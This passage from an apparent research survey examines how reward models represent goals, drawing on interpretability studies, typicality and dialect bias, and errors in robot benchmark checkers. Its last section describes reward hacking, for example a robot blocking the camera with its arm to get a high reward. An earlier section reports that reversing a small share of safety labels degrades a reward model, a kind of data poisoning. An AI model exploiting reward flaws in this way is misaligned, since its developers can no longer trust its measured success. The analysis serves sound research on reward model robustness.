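Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, starts from the reward head instead of from labels chosen in advance. A transformer layer has two parts, an attention block that moves information between words and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word's activations separately. Each part adds its output to a running total. In a model with 32 layers, the final features are therefore the sum of the initial word representation $h_0$ and 64 outputs $o_j$, and the score splits in the same way:

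$$r = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{64} w\cdot o_j + b$$

Here $w$ is the head's weight vector and $b$ is a constant. The term $w \cdot o_j$ is the attribution of part $j$, its direct contribution to the score. Applying $w$ to the running total after each layer also shows at which layer the chosen response starts to score higher than the rejected one.

Nadaf applied this method to about 695 preference pairs in each of two reward models. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen response's lead reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, at around layer 29, for all four kinds of pair tested. In ArmoRM, the lead reached that point 64% to 78% of the way through on average, with much more variation between pairs. The ArmoRM figures are approximate because the model weights its 19 objectives differently for each prompt, but the analysis used the plain average of the 19 directions.

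The method can detect a preference only once it lies along $w$, so earlier layers may represent quality in other directions even when the lead appears only in later layers.

Attribution ranked the last MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness, in both models. Patching gave very different results. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest attribution was 5.6 points, from the last MLP, while the largest patching effect was 30.3 points, from the first MLP. The rank correlation between the two measures across the 64 parts averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

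A part's attribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose one part adds 3 points to the score, and a later part would add the same 3 points if the first didn't. The first part's attribution is 3, but removing it doesn't change the score. Now suppose an early part adds nothing to the score directly but supplies information that every later part needs. Its attribution is zero, but removing it could change the score completely.

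The patching results also warrant caution. Nadaf patched only one pair per dimension in each model, three in all, because each took about half an hour. The 30-point effect is nearly five times Skywork's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs, which is 6.4 points. If the patch had simply made the chosen response look like the rejected one, the change should have been closer to the gap between them. Mixing activations from two different texts may have put the network into a state that no real response produces, a risk that Nadaf acknowledges.

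Nadaf also contrasted activations from pairs of texts to look for directions that represent six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging. In Skywork, adding more of a concept's direction to the activations raised the score linearly. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept locally as a linear direction.

However, the score will change linearly whenever the concept's direction $v$ is added close to a linear head, because adding $\alpha v$ to the final features changes the score by $\alpha\, w\cdot v$. The measured slopes were all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between $v$ and $w$, a nearly constant ratio, as expected from this formula. The slopes therefore provide little information beyond the cosines. Confidence and hedging both raised the score even though they are close to opposites, so the six directions may share some more general quality.

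The results fit shared feature directions in that one vector $w$ scores every response, but this is true of any reward model with a linear head, as the section on training methods explains. The decomposition shows which parts of the network write along $w$, but not whether they do so by comparing a response with an average or with remembered examples.

### Building and editing components

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model itself. They trained it on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 model, using 50 million sequences of general text. They then discarded the later layers and trained a linear head on the components, along with the remaining layers of the language model, using about 80,000 preference pairs. In the resulting design, called SARM, the score is a weighted sum

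$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of component $i$. The version built from the model with 8 billion parameters has 65,536 components, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

Most of the weights have the signs one would hope for. For example, a component that GPT-4o labelled as calculations and programming raises the score, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice lowers it. But the components respond to a wider range of texts than their labels suggest. The one for derogatory content responds to a joke about sausages, and the one for "ethical considerations" also responds to "feel free to ask".

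To test whether they could control the model, Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight $w_i$ of one safety-related component by a constant $c$. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while scores for all other responses hardly changed. Part of this result follows from the formula, because the change in a score is $(c-1)w_i z_i$, which is zero wherever the component's activation $z_i$ is zero. The experiment also showed that the component was active mainly on the intended responses, which the formula does not guarantee.

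SARM uses shared components by design, so its results can't show whether ordinary reward models do the same, but they do show that such components are enough for a good reward model. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The autoencoder was trained without the preference pairs and kept frozen while the rest of the model was trained on them, so its components can't have formed around individual comparisons. However, the trainable layers below it could still learn to activate an unusual combination of components for one memorised answer.

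Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edited existing reward models, which makes their evidence more relevant to ordinary training. Reward models often favour responses with headings, bullet points and bold text. The researchers generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for components that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Setting the top ten to zero in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hardest part of a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers.

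Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and the same components worked across the models. Sun and colleagues took the components from an autoencoder trained on the original language model, so the reward models probably inherited their representation of formatting from pretraining. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a similar idea to single neurons. It selects those whose activity correlates most strongly with a known bias and cancels their effect on the score.

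The formatting experiment is good evidence that reward models use shared features, because components found with one set of prompts changed the rankings on another. But the result is compatible with both prototypes and exemplars, because in the formulas from psychology, setting the attention weight for formatting to zero removes formatting from both the distance to the prototype and the distance to every exemplar.

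### Changing the training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used components to choose which training data to alter, and then retrained the reward model. They trained two small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. For each component of a sparse autoencoder, they compared its total activity on chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with that on rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

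$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all the components and keeps rarely active ones from getting extreme values. From the components with the largest differences in either direction, they kept the 32 that GPT-4o rated as most relevant to safety.

This selection compares class totals, so it would find the same components whether the model represented safety by averages or by many separate cases. GPT-4o's labels can also mislead. It described the top component as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but the component's score of 0.59 means it was more active on the chosen, safer responses. Perhaps the component responds to answers that discuss harm in order to refuse a request.

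Shi and colleagues then ranked the preference pairs by how strongly the 32 components favoured the chosen response, reversed the labels of the highest-ranking pairs and trained new models. These are the results for the smaller model on the safety and chat parts of a benchmark:

| Labels reversed | How they chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | Safety components | 83.1% | 89.1% |
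| 5% | Safety components | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| 5% | Differences in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% | At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |

Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered accuracy on safety by 9 points. This drop is hard to explain by simple averaging. Reversing a pair changes its difference in features from $d$ to $-d$. Even if the 510 pairs had differences ten times as large as usual along some safety direction, the average difference in that direction would shrink by only 10%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to reversed labels because it gives more weight to pairs that it fits badly, and the reversed pairs contradict the rest of what it has learned about safety.

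The damage spread to new safety questions but not to chat, so these pairs influenced more than a single case but less than the whole goal. Clusters, a shared safety direction, or exemplars could each produce this pattern, though exemplars could do so only if similarity falls slowly enough with distance. The ranking divides each response's component activity by its length, which may favour short responses. If many of the 510 pairs involved brief refusals, the new model may have learned something about brief refusals rather than about safety in general.

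### Reward signals inside language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied language models solving problems, mostly in mathematics, and asked whether the activations predict the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. The "reward subsystem" they describe differs from a trained reward model and doesn't involve annotators' preferences.

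Their probe was a small two-layer network. After training it, they removed the inputs with the smallest weights and found that it still predicted success about as well using fewer than 1% of the neurons in one of the model's layers. They called these "value neurons" and called a second group, which tracks sudden changes in the chance of success, "dopamine neurons".

Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing value neurons in one of the four layers changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than 4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt reasoning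 for other reasons.

It might seem that a signal in so few neurons must come from a compact summary such as a prototype. The researchers' own argument for why few neurons could suffice suggests otherwise. The best prediction of success or failure from the activations $h$ depends on just one number:

$$T(h) = \log\frac{p(h\mid\text{success})}{p(h\mid\text{failure})}$$

This holds whatever the shapes of the two distributions, so a prototype model and an exemplar model would both produce a single number. A sparse signal near the end of a computation is therefore little evidence of how the network computed it.

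### Distance to the average or to the nearest examples

No published study seems to have compared a response's distance from the average chosen response with its distance from the nearest training examples, to see which better predicts a reward model's score. Research on robots provides a convenient formula for doing so. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes a reward based on the $k$ successful examples whose features $u$ are closest to the current state's features $z$:

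$$d_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{nearest } k}\|z-u\|^2, \qquad \text{score} = \exp\big[-d_k(z)/\tau\big]$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With $k=1$, only the most similar remembered success counts. With $k$ equal to the number of examples $n$, the formula becomes a prototype model, because

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|z-u_i\|^2 = \|z-\bar u\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

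where $\bar u$ is the average of the examples and the constant is their spread around it. Varying $k$ therefore gives a series of models that runs from exemplars to a prototype. On the shelf with approved placements at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm, the two ends of the series rank positions differently:

| Position of the box | $d_k$ with $k=1$ | $d_k$ with $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 45.5 |
| 5 cm | 16 | 20.5 |
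| 14 cm | 16 | 101.5 |

Boxes at 5 and 14 cm are equally far from the nearest approved placement, so any difference between their scores would have to come from something else, such as their distance from the average.

*DistAL* (2026) reports that the distance from a robot's camera images to their nearest neighbours in the training data predicted failures of the robot's policy better than other common measures of unusual inputs. The study did not test whether this distance predicts a reward model's scores.

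For a preference model, an average over all chosen responses would mix unrelated topics, such as cooking and law. Researchers could instead try to predict how much higher the model scores the chosen response than the rejected one in held-out pairs. One predictor would be how much closer the chosen response is than the rejected one to the average chosen training response, and another would be the same comparison using the nearest chosen training examples. The analysis should also include rejected training responses, since an answer may score badly because it resembles one of them. Length and formatting affect scores and may also affect distances, so the analysis would have to control for both.

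In the last layer, the score is exactly $w\cdot h$, so no measure of distance can predict it better. An earlier layer would be more informative, because the network still has to turn its activations into a score. This would all take little computing power. The features of both responses in 80,000 pairs, at 4,096 two-byte numbers per response, take up about 1.3 gigabytes.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether the network uses either distance. To test this, researchers could move the activations a small step towards the average, after removing the part of the step that points towards or away from the nearest good example, so that the distance to that example barely changes. They could then step towards the example while keeping the distance to the average nearly fixed, and compare both steps with random ones of the same length. If only steps towards the average raise the score,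 the model behaves like a prototype model in that layer, and if only steps towards the nearest good example do, it behaves like an exemplar model. The score may also keep rising as the activations move past the average and every example, which would fit an open-ended direction better than either account.

Researchers would have to keep the steps small to avoid the unnatural states that may have inflated the patching effects in Skywork. If moving towards a training example raised the score, they would also have to retrain the model without that example, to check whether the region around it would score highly anyway.

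## How do reward models score unusual but valid outcomes?

Researchers have measured how reward models score successes that look unlike most others, but nobody has compared a response's distance from the average with its distance from the nearest examples. A model with one prototype should give every unusual success a lower score, because it lies far from the average. An exemplar model should do the same unless its training included a similar case. A rule gives the same score to everything that passes its test.

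Suppose people would accept a box anywhere on a 20 cm shelf and have so far approved placements at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm. The table shows the score at 19 cm as a share of the score at 9 cm, with and without a fifth approved placement at 20 cm.

| Model | Trained on the first four placements | Placement at 20 cm added |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Exemplars | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Rule: "on the shelf" | 1 | 1 |

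The fifth placement greatly affects the exemplar model. In the prototype model, it moves the average 3 cm to the right, which raises both scores by the same factor.

A preference model with a linear head may ignore an unusual feature or reward it, as it can with unusual detail.

### Questions with several correct answers

The closest direct measure is Ties, one of the six parts of Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each of its 102 prompts has several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring some correct answers over others.

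The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether all the correct answers score higher than all the wrong ones. The second is whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. These invented scores show how three models could fare, taking the gap to be the lowest correct score minus the highest wrong one:

| Model | Red | Green | Indigo | Brown (wrong) | Spread | Gap | Checks passed |
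|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Both |
| B | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | First only |
| C | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | Neither |

Model A behaves like a rule. Model B ranks everything correctly, but under the Bradley-Terry model its scores give red a 95% chance of being preferred to indigo, and indigo only a 73% chance of being preferred to brown. A chatbot trained on these scores would gain more by switching from indigo to red than by switching from brown to indigo. Malik and colleagues included the second check because they want the incentive to be correct to outweigh the incentive to give less varied answers. Model C scores a wrong answer above an unusual correct one, which is the mistake that a prototype would most easily explain.

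The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67.2 and 90.6 on Ties. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2. Language models acting as judges got both the highest and lowest scores. Judges that rate each answer from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. This makes a small spread easy to achieve, so their results aren't strictly comparable with those of ordinary reward models.

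Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two collections of preference pairs, called Tulu and Skywork. These are the Ties scores of the best overall model for each combination:

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
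| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 73.1 | – | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 88.3 |

Using both collections gave the best result every time. An exemplar model should benefit from more varied data, because that data is more likely to include an example similar to each unusual answer. But more data would also help a model learn the right rule.

The starting model mattered about as much. With both collections, a reward model built on the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, compared with 76.4 for one built on the instruction-tuned version. A reward model can't recognise indigo as a correct answer unless it has learned that indigo is in the rainbow, and it probably didn't learn this from preference pairs.

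The effect of longer training on the Ties score depended on the learning rate, as it did for the benchmark's overall average. At a rate of 0.000003, three passes through the Tulu data instead of one raised the Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2. At 0.00002, they lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1, a bigger fall than in the overall average. Memorising individual comparisons could have caused this fall by raising the scores of some correct answers and not others. The model could also have become worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

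Newer Ties scores are scarce. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) use RewardBench 2 but leave out its 102 Ties prompts and report results only for the other five parts.

The test is also limited as evidence about prototypes, because its score doesn't depend on which correct answers the model marks down. A model that scores indigo far below red gets the same result as one that scores red far below indigo, but only the first is consistent with a prototype. Researchers could ask people how typical each correct answer is and check whether the typical ones score higher.

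### Typicality bias in human ratings

A reward model might favour typical answers because the people who labelled its data did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They measure typicality as predictability under a language model, and they model a response's reward as

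$$r = u + \alpha \log \pi_0 + \epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the response's true quality, $\pi_0$ is the probability that a base model (one with only pretraining) assigns to it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both ± 0.07.

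The study measured log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) in natural-log units called nats. If one response leads another by one nat, the base model gives its tokens 2.7 times the probability on average. If we treat $\alpha = 0.57$ as a coefficient in the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the response with this lead 64% of the time. With a lead of 0.4 nats, they would prefer it 56% of the time.

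Even a small bias could matter once developers train a chatbot on the rewards. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. If that reference is the base model, the best policy under this reward gives each response a probability $\pi^*$ that satisfies

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_0^{\gamma}\, e^{u/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

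Among equally good answers, only the first factor makes a difference. If the base model gives "red" ten times as often as "indigo" and $\gamma$ is 2, the trained chatbot gives "red" 100 times as often as "indigo". Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this is one reason trained chatbots repeat the same few jokes and stories.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimates of $\alpha$ are per token. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Malik and colleagues used in most of their reinforcement learning, using 0.57 as $\alpha$ without adjusting for length gives a $\gamma$ of 12.4. For a response of 200 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is 0.57/200, which gives a $\gamma$ of only 1.06. If this conversion is right, the bias would have a large effect on one-word answers and a small one on essays.

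The estimates may also include real differences in quality, because two equally correct responses can differ in how clear or complete they are, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The ratings came from people, so they don't measure how much of the bias a reward model learns.

### Language models as judges of stories

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) found much less evidence of a growing preference for predictable text. The study followed two families of language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base models through later training, including direct preference optimisation. At each stage, the models wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

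The models' stories became more predictable after training. A base model from the other family assigned 7% to 9% lower surprisal per token to stories by trained OLMo-2 models than to stories by the OLMo-2 base model. The drop was 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

To measure the judges' preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge 200 pairs and read off the probability that it would name story $x$ as the better one. They then fitted

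$$p_x = a + b\,\Delta_{\text{surprise}} + c\,\Delta_{\text{log length}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{surprise}}$ is how much more surprising story $x$ is than the other story, in nats per token. A negative $b$ means that the judge favours predictable stories.

| Judge | Base model | After imitating examples | After preference optimisation | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
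| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | (same model) |

The stories in an average pair for the OLMo-2 judges differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. For such a pair, the final OLMo-2 judge preferred the more predictable story by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the untrained base model. Zephyr's judges slightly preferred the less predictable story. The uncertainty is considerable because there were only ten story prompts, but the upper bound on how much training increased the preference for predictable stories is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' lower estimate implies that human raters prefer the more predictable text by about 6 points at the same 0.40-nat difference, although those raters judged a different kind of text.

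It is uncertain whether the judges favor predictable or unpredictable stories. Each pair contained stories from two different training stages, and stories from later stages are more predictable, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to distinguish from a preference for later-stage stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for the stage, the slopes for the trained OLMo-2 judges moved close to zero, and two of the three changed sign.

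The two researchers tried to build cleaner pairs of stories, all written by one Zephyr model. Asking it for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Raising the randomness of its word choices did, but some of the stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, yet the narrator wonders how the river can be missing from the map. Choosing the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also produced some that didn't make sense. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and rated the more predictable one as better in six.

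This failure also affects how to interpret the HelpSteer result. If less predictable text is often worse in ways that a correctness rating misses, part of the estimated $\alpha$ reflects the raters' good judgement.

The study doesn't settle how reward models behave, because its judges were language models that answered a question by choosing "A" or "B". A scalar reward model may absorb more human bias, because developers train its scoring head directly on people's comparisons. The wording of the question also affected the judges. One Zephyr judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the intact story 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but preferred the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

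### Familiar styles and unusual phrasing

Reward models do respond to how familiar a text looks, but not in one consistent direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five scalar reward models on 4,800 chatbot responses. They used ten language models to measure each response's style. For language model $m$, let $s_m$ be the log-probability that it gives to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. The measure of style is

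$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s \text{ for the other nine language models}$$

Subtracting the median removes most of what makes a text predictable for language models in general and leaves what makes it especially predictable for $m$.

The average correlation between style and reward, ignoring its sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. All five gave higher scores to text especially familiar to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Three gave lower scores to text familiar to two older Llama 2 models, while a fourth gave such text higher scores.

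Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models, and found that reward models had a slight tendency to favour the style of the language model they were built on. In Fein and colleagues' results, however, the scores of the reward model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B, and 0.24 with that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second correlation may be higher because text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns unusually high probability is better. Both correlations also pool responses to different prompts, although preference training doesn't make scores comparable from one prompt to another. A correlation among responses to the same prompt would be more informative.

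Other experiments in the same paper changed the form of an answer but kept its content correct. For school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues paired an incorrect solution with a correct one of about 170 words, then with a rewrite of the correct one at about 480 words. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution equally often at either length. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose it 81% of the time when it was short and 56% when it was long. An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, chose it 50% of the time when it was short and 84% when it was long.

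The older model had the familiar bias towards longer answers. Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove this bias from their training data, and some seem to have overcorrected. All five models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on average.

Learned features explain these results better than distance from a typical answer does, because the same long solutions scored higher under one model and lower under another. The researchers also removed much of the length effect by editing the last layer. They subtracted the average features of short solutions from those of long ones, then removed the resulting direction from the activations. After this edit, the Allen Institute model chose the long correct solutions 76% of the time. A similar edit greatly reduced the penalty for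 hedging, but the researchers did not find a similarly simple fix for the sensitivity to style.

### The same meaning in another dialect

Dialects offer a fairer test than stories, because two versions of a text can have the same meaning and differ only in form. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) converted 1,843 reward-model benchmark items from mainstream American English into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and tested 17 reward models on both versions.

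All 17 reward models chose the right response less often in African American Language than in mainstream English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one of the serious mistakes, a model scored an answer that revealed a PIN above a refusal when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were in the same dialect. It scored the refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" All the models also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than its translation into African American Language.

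The pattern changed with text that people had written, mostly Twitter posts, which the researchers paired with human translations into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the original significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

Perhaps the models give lower scores to text that is unusual for its setting. African American Language is common on Twitter but rare in a chatbot's answers, and the automatic translations may also sound unnatural (in earlier tests, speakers rated one set of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness). But the researchers scored the posts without a prompt, which is also an unusual input, so the two experiments differ in several ways.

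In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) also found that context matters. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words and word fragments found only in African American Language than to those found only in standard English. In full reasoning problems, they penalized the dialect, but the penalties varied with the task and the model. A separate network that measures similarity in meaning rated the standard and dialect versions as nearly identical, so a large change in meaning is unlikely to explain the penalties. This pattern is hard to explain with a prototype that combines all good answers regardless of context.

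### Why a typicality effect doesn't reveal a prototype

If a reward model scores typical answers higher than unusual ones of equal quality, it might have learned to do so from its annotators. When they choose the more familiar of two good answers, a model trained on their choices can learn to reward predictability. Pretraining could also contribute, since it teaches a language model how probable a text is.

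An exemplar model would favour typical answers too, because they resemble more of the stored cases. Suppose a model has stored 55 approved answers to the rainbow question, 50 of them "red" and five "indigo", and any two different colours have a similarity of 0.1. The summed similarities are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{red: } & 50 + 5 \times 0.1 = 50.5\\
\text{indigo: } & 5 + 50 \times 0.1 = 10\\
\text{brown: } & 55 \times 0.1 = 5.5
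\end{aligned}$$

With logarithms as scores, red gets 3.9, indigo 2.3 and brown 1.7. Red scores much higher than indigo, although both are equally correct and the model contains no average. This model would fail the second check in Ties, because the spread among the correct answers (1.6) is larger than the gap between indigo and brown (0.6).

If the model also stores 55 rejected answers, all "brown", its score can be the logarithm of similarity to successes divided by similarity to failures. Red then gets 2.2, indigo 0.6 and brown −2.3. The spread between red and indigo is still 1.6, but the gap between indigo and brown is now 2.9, so the model passes both checks. An exemplar model can therefore pass or fail Ties depending on whether it uses its stored failures, but it scores the typical answer higher either way.

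To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need the tests described earlier, which retrain the model without an isolated example. The closest existing evidence is that some reward models memorised very brief answers, but it is unknown whether the scores of similar answers also rose.

### Hand-written rules in robot tasks

A rule treats all valid outcomes alike only if its author anticipated them. Simulated robot benchmarks are a good test of this because they usually use a short hand-written program, called a checker, to determine success from the objects' positions. Developers often confirm that a checker accepts a scripted demonstration, but a robot may complete the task another way.

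Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, used a language model to look for errors in the checkers for 142 tasks from three benchmarks. The model compared each instruction with the checker's code, predicted where the two would disagree, and built those situations in the simulator. A second model then looked at pictures of the result. The researchers found 61 distinct errors. The checker accepted an outcome that did not satisfy the instruction in 40 of them and rejected one that did in 21.

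Fifteen of the 21 wrongful rejections came from requirements that were not in the instruction. One checker required two bottles to end up in the centre of the table, when the robot only had to pick them up. Another rejected a stapler correctly placed on a mat because it was turned by 5 degrees. In the other six cases, the checker relied on an indirect signal, such as the command sent to the gripper instead of the gripper's actual state.

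Song and colleagues measured how often this happens by repairing the checkers and scoring existing robot policies' attempts with both the original and repaired versions. The table shows the percentage of recorded failures that the repaired checkers counted as successes.

| Benchmark | Policies in the comparison | Failures that were really successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 5 | 0–3.9% |
| RoboCasa365 | 6 | 0–2.2% |
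| RoboDojo | 6 | 1.0–13.0% |

The highest figure is for a policy called VPP, whose success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. This estimate is rough, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 110 attempts, in which 10 of 77 recorded failures were reclassified as successes. Errors on some individual tasks were much larger than the averages. On the stapler task, the original checker counted none of the attempts by a policy called Evo-1 as successful, while the repaired checker counted most of them.

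These mistakes resemble a prototype model's, because the checkers required features of a typical success that the goal didn't. But a checker rejects every stapler turned beyond its limit and accepts every one within it equally, whereas a prototype model's score would fall gradually as outcomes became less typical. A checker's errors are also easier to correct. Song and colleagues could delete an unnecessary condition from the code and confirm that the repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 scripted demonstrations. To correct a learned reward model, a developer would probably have to collect examples of turned staplers and retrain it.

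## How do reward models score configurations unlike the training examples?

Training robots and chatbots to raise a reward model's score leads them to outcomes that were missing from the reward model's training data. How the model scores these outcomes depends on how it represents the goal. If it scores by similarity to a prototype or to exemplars, the score falls with distance, so a novel outcome scores low. A linear reward head has no maximum, so it can score a novel outcome above every real success.

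### A mug on a coaster

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and its reward model computes two features from a camera image. The first, $x_1$, measures how much of the coaster is hidden, and the second, $x_2$, measures how round the nearest object looks. People have approved outcomes with features (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3), and rejected outcomes at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Here the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction from the section on training methods coincide, and the maximum-margin score is

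$$r = x_1 + x_2 - 3$$

where a positive score means success. One day the robot leaves its arm between the camera and the coaster. The arm hides the coaster completely and doesn't look round at all, so the features are (10, 0).

| Outcome | Linear score | Similarity to the prototype | Summed similarity to exemplars | Success probability from the exemplar ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest success (2, 2) | 1 | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.88 |
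| Strongest success (3, 3) | 3 | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.98 |
| Arm blocks the view (10, 0) | 7 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| Both features extreme (10, 10) | 17 | 0.0000003 | 0.000002 | 0.98 |

The linear head scores the blocked camera higher than every real success. Both similarity totals for the blocked camera are close to zero. The ratio rule, which also uses the stored failures, rates the blocked camera as equally likely to be a success or a failure. But it classifies (10, 10) as a success with full confidence, even though that outcome is over a million times less similar to the successes than (3, 3).

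A linear head rewards only some kinds of novelty. Its score falls if an outcome moves away from the successes in the direction of the failures, and stays the same if one feature rises as much as the other drops. A novel outcome picked at random might therefore score high or low, but a policy repeats whatever scored well.

Deep networks have the same problem for a similar reason. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which divide the input space into regions and make the network linear within each one. A straight line eventually stays within one region. From there, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, under a mild condition, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move farther out in almost any direction.

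The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, which add up similarities to stored points, give all classes roughly equal probabilities for inputs far from the data. These networks resemble exemplar models but avoid the ratio rule's overconfidence because they take the exponential of each class's total before dividing. With two classes, if both totals are near zero, their exponentials are both about 1, so each class gets a probability of about 0.5. With the eight stored examples above and equal weights, such a network would return 0.50 for both (10, 0) and (10, 10).

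The proof about ReLU networks assumes inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to pixels, whose values are bounded. A linear head's score is also bounded in language models that keep the length of their feature vectors roughly constant. But a bounded score doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring outcome is a success.

### Policies that exploit goal classifiers

Early work on goal classifiers ran into this problem. VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps retraining the classifier with the policy's latest states as failures. In the mug example, the robot's first attempt to block the camera would add a failure at (10, 0), and the maximum-margin score would become

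$$r = 0.2\,x_1 + 1.8\,x_2 - 3$$

The blocked camera now gets −1, and the real successes still get at least 1. But the correction makes another false positive worse, raising the score of a round lid lying beside the coaster, at (0, 10), from 7 to 15. If the robot then tries the lid, no linear score on these two features can reject both tricks and still accept the four successes, because the successes all lie inside the triangle formed by (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The network has to learn a new feature, such as whether a round object is covering the coaster.

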